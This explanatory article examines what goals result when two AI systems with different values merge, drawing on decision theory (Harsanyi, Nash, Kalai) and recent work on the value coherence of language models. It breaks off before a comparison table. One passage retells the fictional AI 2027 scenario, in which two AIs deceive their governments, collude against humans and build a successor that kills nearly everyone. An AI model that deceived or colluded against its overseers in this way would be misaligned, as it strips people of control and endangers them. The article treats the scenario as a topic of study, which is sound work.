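# What goals result when two AI systems with different values combine into one

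## What does it mean for two AI systems to combine into one?

Two AI systems with different aims can become a single system that holds the resources of both. The two might design a successor together, the companies or states that own them might order a shared replacement, or an engineer might blend the two trained networks into one. The original systems are the parents, and the result is the merged system. It may pursue one parent's aims, a compromise, or aims that neither parent had. Long before language models existed, economists, statisticians and logicians studied similar problems, such as how to combine the preferences of a committee's members or the opinions of a panel of experts.

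### Goals, beliefs and agreement

One AI might want only paperclips and another only staples, with 100 tonnes of steel between them. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent. The paperclip AI's utility might run from 0, when none of the steel becomes paperclips, to 1, when all of it does. If every tonne counts equally, 40 tonnes of paperclips have a utility of 0.4.

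The scale matters most when outcomes are uncertain. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. A gamble with a 70% chance of all the steel and a 30% chance of none has an expected utility of 0.7, so the paperclip AI prefers it to a guaranteed 60 tonnes, which has a utility of 0.6. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) imagined AIs whose utility is 1 if at least 60% of the available material becomes their item and 0 otherwise. Such an AI prefers the guaranteed 60 tonnes, which has a utility of 1, to the gamble, which still has an expected utility of 0.7.

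The usual reason for describing an agent this way is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes come with known probabilities, and it assumes four things:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
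- If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both (independence).

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Its choices determine that function except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. So a utility of 0.4 for the paperclip AI can't be compared with a utility of 0.4 for the staple AI. Multiplying all of the staple AI's utilities by ten would not change its behaviour, but it would change any sum of the two AIs' utilities.

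Agents also differ in what they believe. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing new evidence. Suppose the paperclip AI starts out 80% confident that a certain asteroid contains iron, and the staple AI 30%. Both then see a positive result from a test that is right nine times in ten. By the rules of probability, the paperclip AI moves to about 97% and the staple AI to about 79%. They still disagree after reasoning correctly from the same evidence because they started with different priors.

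An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. If Dai's two threshold AIs split the steel equally, each gets 50 tonnes, misses its 60-tonne threshold and has a utility of 0. This split is not Pareto-optimal, because tossing a coin for the whole stock gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The coin toss is Pareto-optimal, because at most one AI can reach its threshold, so their chances of success cannot add up to more than one. A Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair, since giving all the steel to the paperclip AI is also Pareto-optimal.

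An AI usually acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person, company or state. A stationery firm that builds an AI to make paperclips presumably wants profits and a habitable planet, but the AI may have neither goal. A merger that serves the goals of both AIs can therefore ruin both principals.

### Three ways of combining

Two AIs can combine by building a third, called a joint successor. They agree on what it should pursue and transfer their information and assets to it. Most of the theory concerns this case. In the simplest proposal, the new AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the original AIs' utility functions, and the original AIs must agree on the weights.

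A commissioned system is a single AI that two principals, such as two firms or two governments, order to serve them both. The two agree on its goals, and any AIs they already own need not be involved. The principals face the same choice among compromises, but they also may not get the system they ordered, because training does not reliably produce the goals that designers specify.

Weight averaging combines two neural networks directly. A neural network is a very long list of trained numbers, called weights. If two networks have the same layout, an engineer can average their lists entry by entry, so 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other become 0.5. Language model developers do this to pool the skills of two models without further training.

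The parents of a joint successor and the buyers of a commissioned system deliberately choose its goal, though they may choose badly or fail to instil it. Someone who averages the weights of two networks doesn't choose a goal for the merged system. No single weight stands for a goal such as making paperclips, so the merged system's goals are whatever the averaged weights happen to produce.

### Where the idea came from

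Dai (2008) proposed the joint successor in *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 post to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees serve themselves instead of the firm. An AI built to pursue the agreed goal has no such private interests, so two AIs could merge and avoid both kinds of cost. They would only need to check, while building the new AI, that it will pursue that goal, which Dai thought much easier than verifying the code an existing AI is running.

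He concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might come close to this by all adopting the same utility function. That process could stall at two blocs, since they would have no third party to vouch for the deal.

Within two months, Dai described a difficulty in a second post, which is also the source of the 60% threshold. A successor that values the paperclip goal and the staple goal equally will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny, rather than choose at random. An AI that knows beforehand that its own goal is less likely to succeed will therefore refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two agents who are rational by the standard theory may be willing to merge only into an agent that is not, and he showed that different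 priors can block a merger in a similar way.

Ten years later, the blogger Scott Alexander restated the idea more memorably in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*. LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, quotes the passage under the name "values handshake". In the passage, an AI built by humans is turning the universe into paperclips when it meets an alien AI that is turning it into thumbtacks. War would waste resources on weapons. It might also destroy the loser, leave the winner too weak to face a third power, or drive the loser to scorched-earth tactics. Both AIs can predict who would win, so fighting is pointless. If the odds are 60-40 for paperclips, each can rewrite itself as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This is a ratio of output, which is different from weighting the two utility functions 60-40.

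Alexander's successor also does better than a treaty that gives each side half the universe, because it can put every resource to its best use without negotiation. Suppose one region can yield either 10 units of paperclips or 5 of thumbtacks, and another can yield either 5 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each region, one makes 7.5 units of paperclips and the other makes 7.5 of thumbtacks. A merged system that uses the first region for paperclips and the second for thumbtacks makes 10 units of each.

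Alexander later helped write the best-known fictional merger, which appears in the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast in the form of a story. By 2028 an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have acquired different goals, neither of which their makers intended. The AIs agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its own government to arm against the other's. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and seek the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. The deal deceives the humans, but it is a real compromise between the AIs. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story thus combines two kinds of merger, since the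 governments believe they have commissioned a shared system while the AIs have built themselves a joint successor.

*AI 2027* is vague about what the compromise contains. Its closing paragraphs describe the remade Earth as a utopia for Agent-4, the American AI's predecessor, but don't explain what DeepCent-2 gets.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, reuses the name Consensus-1 for a different kind of system. Three AIs design it to enforce a division of outer space that gives 50% to one of them and 25% to each of the others. The three AIs survive and keep their own goals, and Consensus-1 acts as an arbiter between them without blending their values.

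### Would AI systems merge at all?

The main argument for expecting mergers is that they avoid the losses from conflict, and a merger might succeed where a promise would fail. Suppose the two AIs agree to draw lots instead of fighting, using Alexander's odds of 60% for paperclips. If nothing binds the paperclip AI, it can lose the draw and attack anyway, with a 60% chance of winning the fight. Its total chance of winning rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a thumbtack AI that foresees this will not agree to the draw. Once both AIs have handed everything to a successor, no separate paperclip AI remains to break the deal.

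Some who hold this view also argue that two AIs in communication are already one agent. They reason that a single AI with some other utility function would have chosen whatever joint plan the two settle on, so there is no deep fact about how many AIs there are. But two people who jointly program a robot, give it all they own and then die have changed something, because either could have backed out before the handover. Describing the pair as one agent also doesn't help them agree on a plan.

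Sceptics about the timing accept that AIs may eventually coordinate better than people do, but expect this ability to grow gradually, which would give humans time to notice power concentrating. Even the strong usually lose less through law and trade than through war. Software that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break an agreement and hide more easily than a person can.

A more fundamental doubt is whether a trained network has a goal that could be extracted and combined with another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring x to y, y to z and z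 to x.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They wrote each of 100 of those outcomes as a sequence of seven versions, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences passed, and larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning switched off, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole sequence, although a sequence also passes if the model picks every version equally often. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1% but had notably flat sequences. The models do have preferences of a sort, since in about 95% of the outcomes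 tested, knowing how attractive a version was helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. Adding two such models' utilities would still mean adding rough estimates.

Behaviour on long tasks supports the same conclusion. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same problems and split their errors into a consistent part, as if the model were aiming at the wrong target, and a part that varied from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share that varied. The study tested models from 2025 on tasks with known right answers, and a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them is random. Still, when a system's mistakes vary from run to run, it is hard to describe them as the pursuit of one wrong goal.

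Goals for a single task are easier to find. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model just before it began the next step of a program. They found that step encoded in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text. When they copied those outputs into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. The model does not seem to carry the goal forward, however, and the researchers propose that it keeps re-reading the instructions and comparing them with the work done so far.

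If so, much of what such a system pursues comes from its prompt. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Their network weights are identical, so averaging them would change nothing, and merging their goals would mean writing a new prompt. The merger stories depend on a different kind of goal, a lasting preference that appears across many prompts.

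Those who expect mergers have two replies. First, AIs could negotiate a written compromise and train a successor on it without extracting utility functions from themselves. *AI 2027* argues that anyone able to align a superintelligence to a specification could align it to a treaty. Second, if merging is a large advantage, competition may favour AIs whose values are explicit enough to merge. But the scenario also gives the doubters some support, because Agent-4 is still a jumble of competing drives and the redesigned Agent-5 makes the bargain with the Chinese AI.

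## If the two agree on the facts, must the merged goal be a weighted sum?

The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that, under conditions that look mild, the merged goal must be a weighted sum. He was writing about how a society should rank policies that affect its members, but the same mathematics applies when the members are two AIs and the society is the system they build.

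### Harsanyi's theorem

Call the parents' utility functions U1 and U2, and the merged system's utility function W. The theorem has three premises:

- Each parent ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The merged system does so too, and uses the same probabilities as the parents.
- The Pareto principle holds. If both parents are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged system. If one parent prefers a lottery and the other likes it at least as much as the alternative, the merged system prefers it.

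It follows that W = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + c, where w1 and w2 are the two parties' positive weights and c is a constant that does not affect any choice.

The premise that both parents assign the same probabilities suits roulette better than horse racing, where bettors can disagree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that economists use the word "risk" only for cases like roulette, where everyone uses the same odds, and that Harsanyi's theorem applies to those cases. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that the theorem fails when the parents start from different priors.

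The signs of the weights depend on the exact form of the Pareto principle. Pivato distinguishes the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged system only has to be indifferent whenever both parents are, W is still a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative. Hänni (2023) points out in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* that W = −U1 − U2 passes this test, even though such a system would work to frustrate both parents. If the system must like one lottery at least as much as another whenever both parents do, the weights can't be negative. A weight can still be zero, in which case the system ignores that parent completely. Only the full principle in the list above makes both weights positive.

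A real merged system would probably respect its parents' shared preferences only roughly. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the system violates the Pareto conditions by no more than some margin, its utility function stays within half that margin of a weighted sum. The result still assumes that the merged system has a utility function.

### Why the sum follows

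The proof is easy to draw using Alexander's two regions, each of which yields 10 units of the product it suits or 5 of the other. Let each AI's utility be the number of units it gets. Every plan is a point on a graph, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the thumbtack AI's on the vertical axis. Making only paperclips gives (15, 0), making only thumbtacks gives (0, 15), and using each region for what it does best gives (10, 10). A lottery between two plans lies on the straight line between their points, so a coin toss between (15, 0) and (0, 15) gives (7.5, 7.5). Because the AIs can use lotteries with any odds, the set of achievable points is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

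The points that are better for both AIs than a Pareto-optimal plan such as (10, 10) lie above it and to its right, and none of them is achievable. Two convex regions that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, so some line passes through (10, 10) with every achievable point on or below it and every improvement above it. The line u1 + u2 = 20 does this, since (15, 0) and (0, 15) each add up to only 15. In general the line has the equation w1·u1 + w2·u2 = k. Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then slope upwards and cut into the region of improvements. No achievable plan lies above the line, so (10, 10) has the highest possible value of w1·u1 + w2·u2.

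Every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the two systems' utilities, whether or not the merged system has a utility function. The 2013 LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, which credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, used it to argue that an agent with several competing values should choose one weighted sum of them to maximise.

Harsanyi's theorem has a stronger conclusion, that a single pair of weights governs every choice the merged system makes. This depends on the premise that the system maximises expected utility. By the Pareto principle, it is indifferent between any two plans at the same point of the graph, so its utility depends only on the point. Suppose its utility is 0 at (0, 0), where both regions lie idle, 3 at (10, 0) and 2 at (0, 10). A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is then worth 2.5 to it. That toss gives each parent an expected 5 units, and so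 does a toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0). Both parents are indifferent between the two tosses, so the merged system must be too. The second toss is worth half as much as (10, 10), so (10, 10) is worth 5, the sum of 3 and 2.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) bases its proof on this comparison between a lottery in which the parties win or lose together and one in which exactly one of them wins. Repeating the comparison with other points and odds gives W = 0.3·u1 + 0.2·u2 everywhere. On the graph, points of equal merged utility form straight parallel lines, and the system picks the plan in the achievable set that lies on the highest line.

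### What the theorem leaves open

Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi showed the merged utility is a weighted sum but did not identify the weights. They could be 3 to 2 or 1,000 to 1. A party's weight also doesn't measure its influence, because the weight depends on the arbitrary unit of that party's utility scale. Harsanyi wrote in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that we cannot add different people's utilities unless they are all in the same units. How two AIs might agree on units and weights is a separate problem.

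There is also a long dispute, which Mongin and Pivato trace to the economist Amartya Sen, about whether Harsanyi's sum should be called "utilitarian". The objection is that a utility function describing someone's choices between lotteries does not necessarily measure how well that person's life goes. This dispute does not matter for predicting what the two AIs' successor will do.

Critics raised a more serious objection in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. Two AIs might first look at every achievable outcome, choose one they can both accept, and only then work out the weights that lead to it. In that case, they make the decision before they have a weighted sum. If their options later change, the same standard of what is acceptable may require different weights, in which case no single weighted sum can reproduce that standard. The post's defender replied that AIs with probabilities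 over the options they will face should choose one policy for all of them in advance, and that a Pareto-optimal policy of this kind again maximises a single weighted sum.

### What a fixed sum does in practice

Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI share 100 tonnes of steel and agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Each AI's utility rises evenly from 0 to 1 as its share goes from none of the steel to all of it. Moving a tonne from staples to paperclips adds 0.006 to the weighted sum for paperclips and subtracts 0.004 for staples, so the merged system moves every tonne and makes no staples. Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 give the same result. With equal weights, the system is indifferent between all divisions of the steel, including the two in which one parent gets nothing. This happens because the frontier (the line of Pareto-optimal points) is straight, and on a straight frontier a weighted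 sum is either highest at one end or the same at every point.

The merged system compromises when the frontier bulges outwards. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, it values its first tonnes more than its last, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 69 tonnes to paperclips and 31 to staples. Alexander's two regions have a frontier with a corner at (10, 10), and the merged system picks that corner when the ratio of weights is between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. Outside that range, it switches to making only one product.

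The successor can also abandon one goal because the other takes fewer resources to satisfy. Suppose it gets one point for every million paperclips and one for every million staples, and a tonne of steel makes a million of either. After the merger it finds a way to make two million staples from a tonne. Staples now earn two points per tonne and paperclips one, so it stops making paperclips, even though the weights haven't changed. This also depends on the staple goal having no upper limit. If the goal had been only ten million staples, the successor would have used five of its 100 tonnes of steel for staples and the other 95 for paperclips.

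Even so, both AIs might accept the risk beforehand. Suppose they know that one product will need half as much steel as the other, but think it equally likely to be either one. A successor with equal weights will put all 100 tonnes into the product that needs less steel, which gives each AI an even chance of 200 million units, or 100 million on average. If the successor always split the steel equally, each AI would average only 75 million. If it always made equal numbers of both products, each would get about 67 million. This argument for choosing a policy in advance works because neither AI knows which of them will lose.

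### The 60% example

In Dai's example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe is turned into what it wants, and 0 otherwise. Both know the odds beforehand. A merged system would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip threshold if it tried, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple threshold if it tried for that instead. If the AIs fight, each has a 40% chance of reaching its own threshold, and there is a 20% chance that both fail.

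Pursuing paperclips gives the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.95 and the staple AI 0, while pursuing staples gives them 0 and 0.94. With equal weights, the merged system pursues paperclips, so the staple AI refuses to join because it would have had a 40% chance of winning a war. If the staple AI's weight is 2% higher, the system pursues staples and the paperclip AI refuses. The two goals tie only when the paperclip AI's weight and the staple AI's weight are in the ratio 94 to 95. The system is then indifferent between paperclips, staples and every lottery over the two, so it has no reason to toss a fair coin, and the slightest change in the odds would break the tie. A fixed weighted sum therefore can't reliably give both AIs a chance at their goals.

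The AIs can solve this by tossing a coin before they merge and building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. A fair coin gives them expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.47, which both prefer to war, but they would both accept any chance of the paperclip goal winning from roughly 42% to 57%. The toss is consistent with the line argument because it lies on the straight line between (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.94), so it shares the highest score on the tied sum with other plans.

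A more general proposal is to draw the weights at random. The AIs bargain over a probability distribution on pairs of weights, sample from it once, and build a successor with the pair they draw. In Dai's example, the pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability one half. In Alexander's regions, the AIs could give weights of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1 equal chances. The first pair leads to (15, 0) and the second to (10, 10), for an average of (12.5, 5). If there are finitely many basic plans, the AIs can reach every Pareto-optimal point this way. Each such point is a corner or a mixture of corners, and each of those corners is the unique best plan for some weights.

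The AIs have to hold the draw before the handover, because a successor that already has its weighted sum as a goal has no reason to hold a draw. The draw also has to be binding, like any draw between them.

### Should the merged system itself want the coin toss?

Dai's AIs want a lottery because each wants a chance of winning. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a society should want one for the sake of fairness, and so should not maximise expected utility. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. The government can give the good to A, or it can toss a coin to decide who gets it. If giving the good to A is as desirable as giving it to B, the independence axiom implies that the toss is as desirable as either. A government that maximises expected utility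 can therefore never strictly prefer the toss. Many people would prefer it, because it gives both citizens a chance.

Defenders of expected utility can answer that the outcomes need a fuller description. "B loses a fair toss" could count as a different and better outcome than "B never had a chance". *Fairness and risk attitudes* grants some truth to this but leaves open whether any redescription can capture Diamond's judgement without contradiction. In a merger, however, if the parents care only about paperclips and staples, they are indifferent between losing after a toss and losing without one. A merged system that cares about the difference violates the Pareto principle, so Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies to it. Without redescription, the conflict is hard to avoid, since *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fair chances are inconsistent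 with the independence axiom.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who studies the theory of rational agents, gives up the axiom. He calls his alternative geometric rationality, and *Unpacking geometric rationality*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, restates it in simpler steps. With two equally weighted parties, the agent maximises the product of their expected utilities. In Dai's example, pursuing one goal for certain gives a product of zero. A lottery with probability p of paperclips gives 0.95p × 0.94(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The merged system therefore strictly prefers a fair coin flip between the two goals, and a small change in the odds of success doesn't alter that preference.

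In the product rule, unequal weights become exponents. If the system divides 100 tonnes of steel to maximise U1^0.6 × U2^0.4, it uses 60 tonnes for paperclips and 40 for staples, which is the mix Alexander described. If it maximises a sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, it makes only paperclips.

The main reply is that an agent that breaks the independence axiom may not stick to its own plans. Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. To maximise the product of expected utilities, the system should toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. Suppose the first person wins the toss. Keeping to the plan would give utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money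 to the loser would give 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A system that recalculates after the toss will therefore give the winner's money to the loser. If both people foresee this, each expects only 6.5 before the toss.

Harsanyi made a similar objection to Diamond in 1975. If fairness requires a coin toss, it seems to require another once the coin has landed, and so on forever. He also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery of birth. Epstein and Segal answer that a loser who had a fair chance no longer has an equal claim, so the system should take past chances into account. In their example, the system adds 12 times the winner's utility and 2 times the loser's to the product, so the original plan scores 172 and the alternative 156. Garrabrant similarly answers that the agent should follow the policy it would have chosen at the start, and keep counting what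 each party stood to gain in possibilities that didn't come about.

A successor that maximises an equally weighted sum needs no such memory. After the toss it keeps to the plan, because 12 + 2 is more than 10 + 3. But a system that maximises expected utility in this way gives no weight to fair chances or to who gets the health, so the parents have to provide for fairness themselves by tossing the coin before they build it. A system that maximises the product can't judge a choice by its remaining consequences alone. It also needs a record of the chances each parent has had, so an observer who sees only its present options can't predict what it will do.

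Peitler and Schlag show that the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, cannot come from a single preference that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Parents who can foresee all their options could still use the product to choose a plan, then build a successor with the weights, or the lottery over weights, that carries it out. But if the options change in a way they did not foresee, the successor will keep its old weights, even where the product rule would have led the parents to choose new ones.

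## How much weight does each side's values get?

Harsanyi's theorem makes the merged goal a weighted sum of the parents' utilities but doesn't specify the weights. An agent's choices determine its utilities only up to a zero point and a unit, so the parents must agree on comparable units before equal weights define a specific merged goal. With that agreement in place, equal weights look natural when neither parent has a better claim than the other.

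### Two scales with no common unit

Suppose two AIs, A and B, divide one unit of a resource. A gets a share x and has a utility of x. B gets the rest and has a utility of √(1 − x). If they don't reach a deal, both get 0. A values each additional bit of the resource equally, while B values each additional bit less than the one before. A quarter of the resource gives B a utility of 0.5, so B likes a sure quarter as much as an even chance of getting the whole or nothing.

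Suppose A and B divide a resource, and A's utility is its share, x, while B's is √(1 − x). A merged system that weights the two equally maximises x + √(1 − x), which gives A 0.75 of the resource. But 2√(1 − x) describes B's preferences just as well, and with that version the equally weighted sum is highest at x = 0, so B gets everything. Inspecting B's code would not show which version is right, since both produce the same behaviour.

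Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, describe the ratio of two parties' weights as a rate for converting one party's utility differences into the other's. The rate depends on the scale used to represent each party's utility. The choice of scales needs a separate justification, and economists have offered several.

### Nash's product

The mathematician John Nash removed half of the ambiguity with the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if no merger took place. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set both utilities to zero there, which leaves only the units open. He then looked for a rule that picks one achievable point as the bargain and meets four conditions:

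- Changing either party's unit does not change the bargain (scale invariance).
- No other achievable point is better for both parties (Pareto optimality).
- If the set of achievable points looks the same with the parties swapped, both gain equally (symmetry).
- If the parties would choose a point from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it (contraction independence).

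The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the point where the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point is largest. In the example, this product is x√(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.667, where A has a utility of 0.667 and B has 0.577.

The proof first changes the units of utility, multiplying A's utilities by 1.5 and B's by 1.732, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No achievable point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The achievable set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose upper edge lies on the line u1 + u2 = 2. In the larger set, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies both symmetry and Pareto optimality, so it is the bargain there. By contraction independence, it is also the bargain in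 the original set.

If both AIs valued the resource evenly, each would get half. B gets only a third because it is more averse to risk. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same pair of curves for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. Under Nash's rule, any party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

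Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. These assumptions may fit AIs better than people. He meant the rule as a prediction, and later game theory gave it some support. In one model, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. As they become more patient, the outcome approaches the one Nash's rule predicts. But other negotiating procedures lead to other rules.

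### Kalai's two rules

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose the AIs can choose a plan worth 0.75 to each, a plan worth 1 to A and nothing to B, a plan worth 1 to B and nothing to A, or any lottery over the three. Nash's rule gives each AI 0.75. The AIs then discover another plan, worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. The product of the two AIs' values is 0.7 under the new plan and 0.5625 under the old one, so Nash's rule switches to the new plan. B drops from 0.75 to 0.7, even though the discovery only added an option.

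*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps three of Nash's four axioms and replaces contraction independence with a requirement that if the options expand without changing the best that one party could hope for, the other party must not lose. The only rule that satisfies all four axioms gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could get from a deal that the other would accept. After the discovery, this rule selects a lottery that gives both AIs 0.769. In the resource example, each AI's largest possible gain is 1, so the rule sets x equal to √(1 − x). A gets 0.618 of the resource, and both AIs have a utility of 0.618.

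In 1977 Kalai proposed the egalitarian rule, which gives both parties the same gain in utility. Under this rule, neither party loses when the options expand, even if the other party's best possible outcome changes. But the rule is not scale invariant. In the resource example, it also gives A 0.618. Doubling B's utilities sets x equal to 2√(1 − x) and raises A's share to 0.828, because B now needs less of the resource to match A's utility. In contrast, the same doubling gave B everything when the merged system maximised a plain sum. As Kıbrıs notes, the egalitarian rule treats the parties' utilities as comparable, so someone has to choose a common unit before applying it.

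### Scales from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism puts both parties' utilities on a common scale by setting each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then adds them with equal weights. In the resource example, both scales already run from 0 to 1, so A gets 0.75. Doubling B's utilities makes no difference because the rescaling undoes it.

Karni and Weymark defend these scales by measuring the strength of a preference in chances. For example, getting a quarter of the resource instead of nothing is worth as much to B as a 50% chance of B's best outcome, but it is worth only as much to A as a 25% chance of A's best outcome. They add one condition to Harsanyi's premises. If two parties have opposite preferences between two options, equally strong by this measure, and nobody else cares, the merged preference must rank the options equally. This condition makes the weights equal.

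They acknowledge that the measure is an ethical choice. It treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if their capacities differ. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that this assumption rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration. The assumption is harder to accept for two AIs than for two people, because an AI with one trivial preference gets as wide a scale as an AI that represents a country.

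### Arrow's theorem and two ways around it

Relative utilitarianism also conflicts with a theorem Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. He showed that no rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few mild demands. The group ranking must be complete and transitive, it must respect unanimous preferences, and no individual may dictate it. The choice from a menu of options must also not depend on how people rank options outside the menu, a demand Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

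Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumed, without stating it, what they call menu independence: removing options never changes how the group ranks the rest. They prove a version of the theorem for parties with utility functions. No rule can satisfy both kinds of independence, treat the parties alike, respect the Pareto principle and always produce a merged preference that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

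For example, suppose A ranks three plans in the order x, y, z, and B ranks them z, x, y. They disagree about x and z, so a rule that favours neither party nor either plan, and that can use no information about other plans, must rank x and z equally. It must also rank y and z equally, for the same reason. Since x and y are both tied with z, they must be tied with each other, although both parties prefer x to y.

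Peitler and Schlag argue that the demands are too strict, using a borrowed example about five children. Outcome x gives four of the children 1,001 toys each instead of the 1,000 they would get under y, but the fifth child dies of an illness that y would cure. Four of the five prefer x, so x looks better when only x and y are compared. Comparing them with other outcomes is necessary to see how lopsided the stakes are. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) had already made the general point that evidence of one person's preference being stronger than another's has to come from how each ranks other alternatives.

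There are two ways out, and both lead to a form of relative utilitarianism:

- **Menu-contingent:** the 0-to-1 scales run from the worst to the best option on the menu. This gives up menu independence.
- **Setting-contingent:** the scales run from the worst to the best outcome that could conceivably arise, whether or not it is available now. This gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is the rule that Dhillon and Mertens had derived from weaker versions of Arrow's axioms.

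In both cases the weights are equal because the parties are treated alike. Giving A its best outcome and B its worst must rank the same as giving B its best and A its worst. When each party's values are scaled from 0 to 1, only equal weights make the two rank the same.

Each side's share can depend heavily on which outcomes are listed as conceivable. Suppose A and B have one unit to divide, but their list also includes outcomes in which they had two. A's best outcome is now worth 2 instead of 1, while B's is worth √2, about 1.41, instead of 1. Dividing by these larger maximums shrinks A's utilities more than B's, so A's share falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the list includes outcomes with four units, A gets nothing. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the list of outcomes to each case could justify almost any choice. Two AIs that agree on relative utilitarianism would still have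 to negotiate over what to put on the list.

### From the bargain to the weights

Every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, including the point Nash's rule selects, even though the rule has no explicit weights. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor stresses in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that one can therefore work backwards from an outcome to how much each party counted. At the Nash point in the resource example, a tiny increase in A's utility lowers B's by 0.866 times as much. The weighted sum is highest there only if the weighted gain and loss cancel, so A's weight must be 0.866 times B's.

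A quicker way to find the weights is to divide 1 by each party's gain, because the weights at a Nash point are proportional to these values. Here that gives 1.5 for A and 1.732 for B, the same numbers that rescaled the point to (1, 1) in Nash's proof.

The table compares the rules. The second column gives A's weight as a multiple of B's, using the original scales. The last column gives A's share if A could get a utility of 0.3 without a deal.

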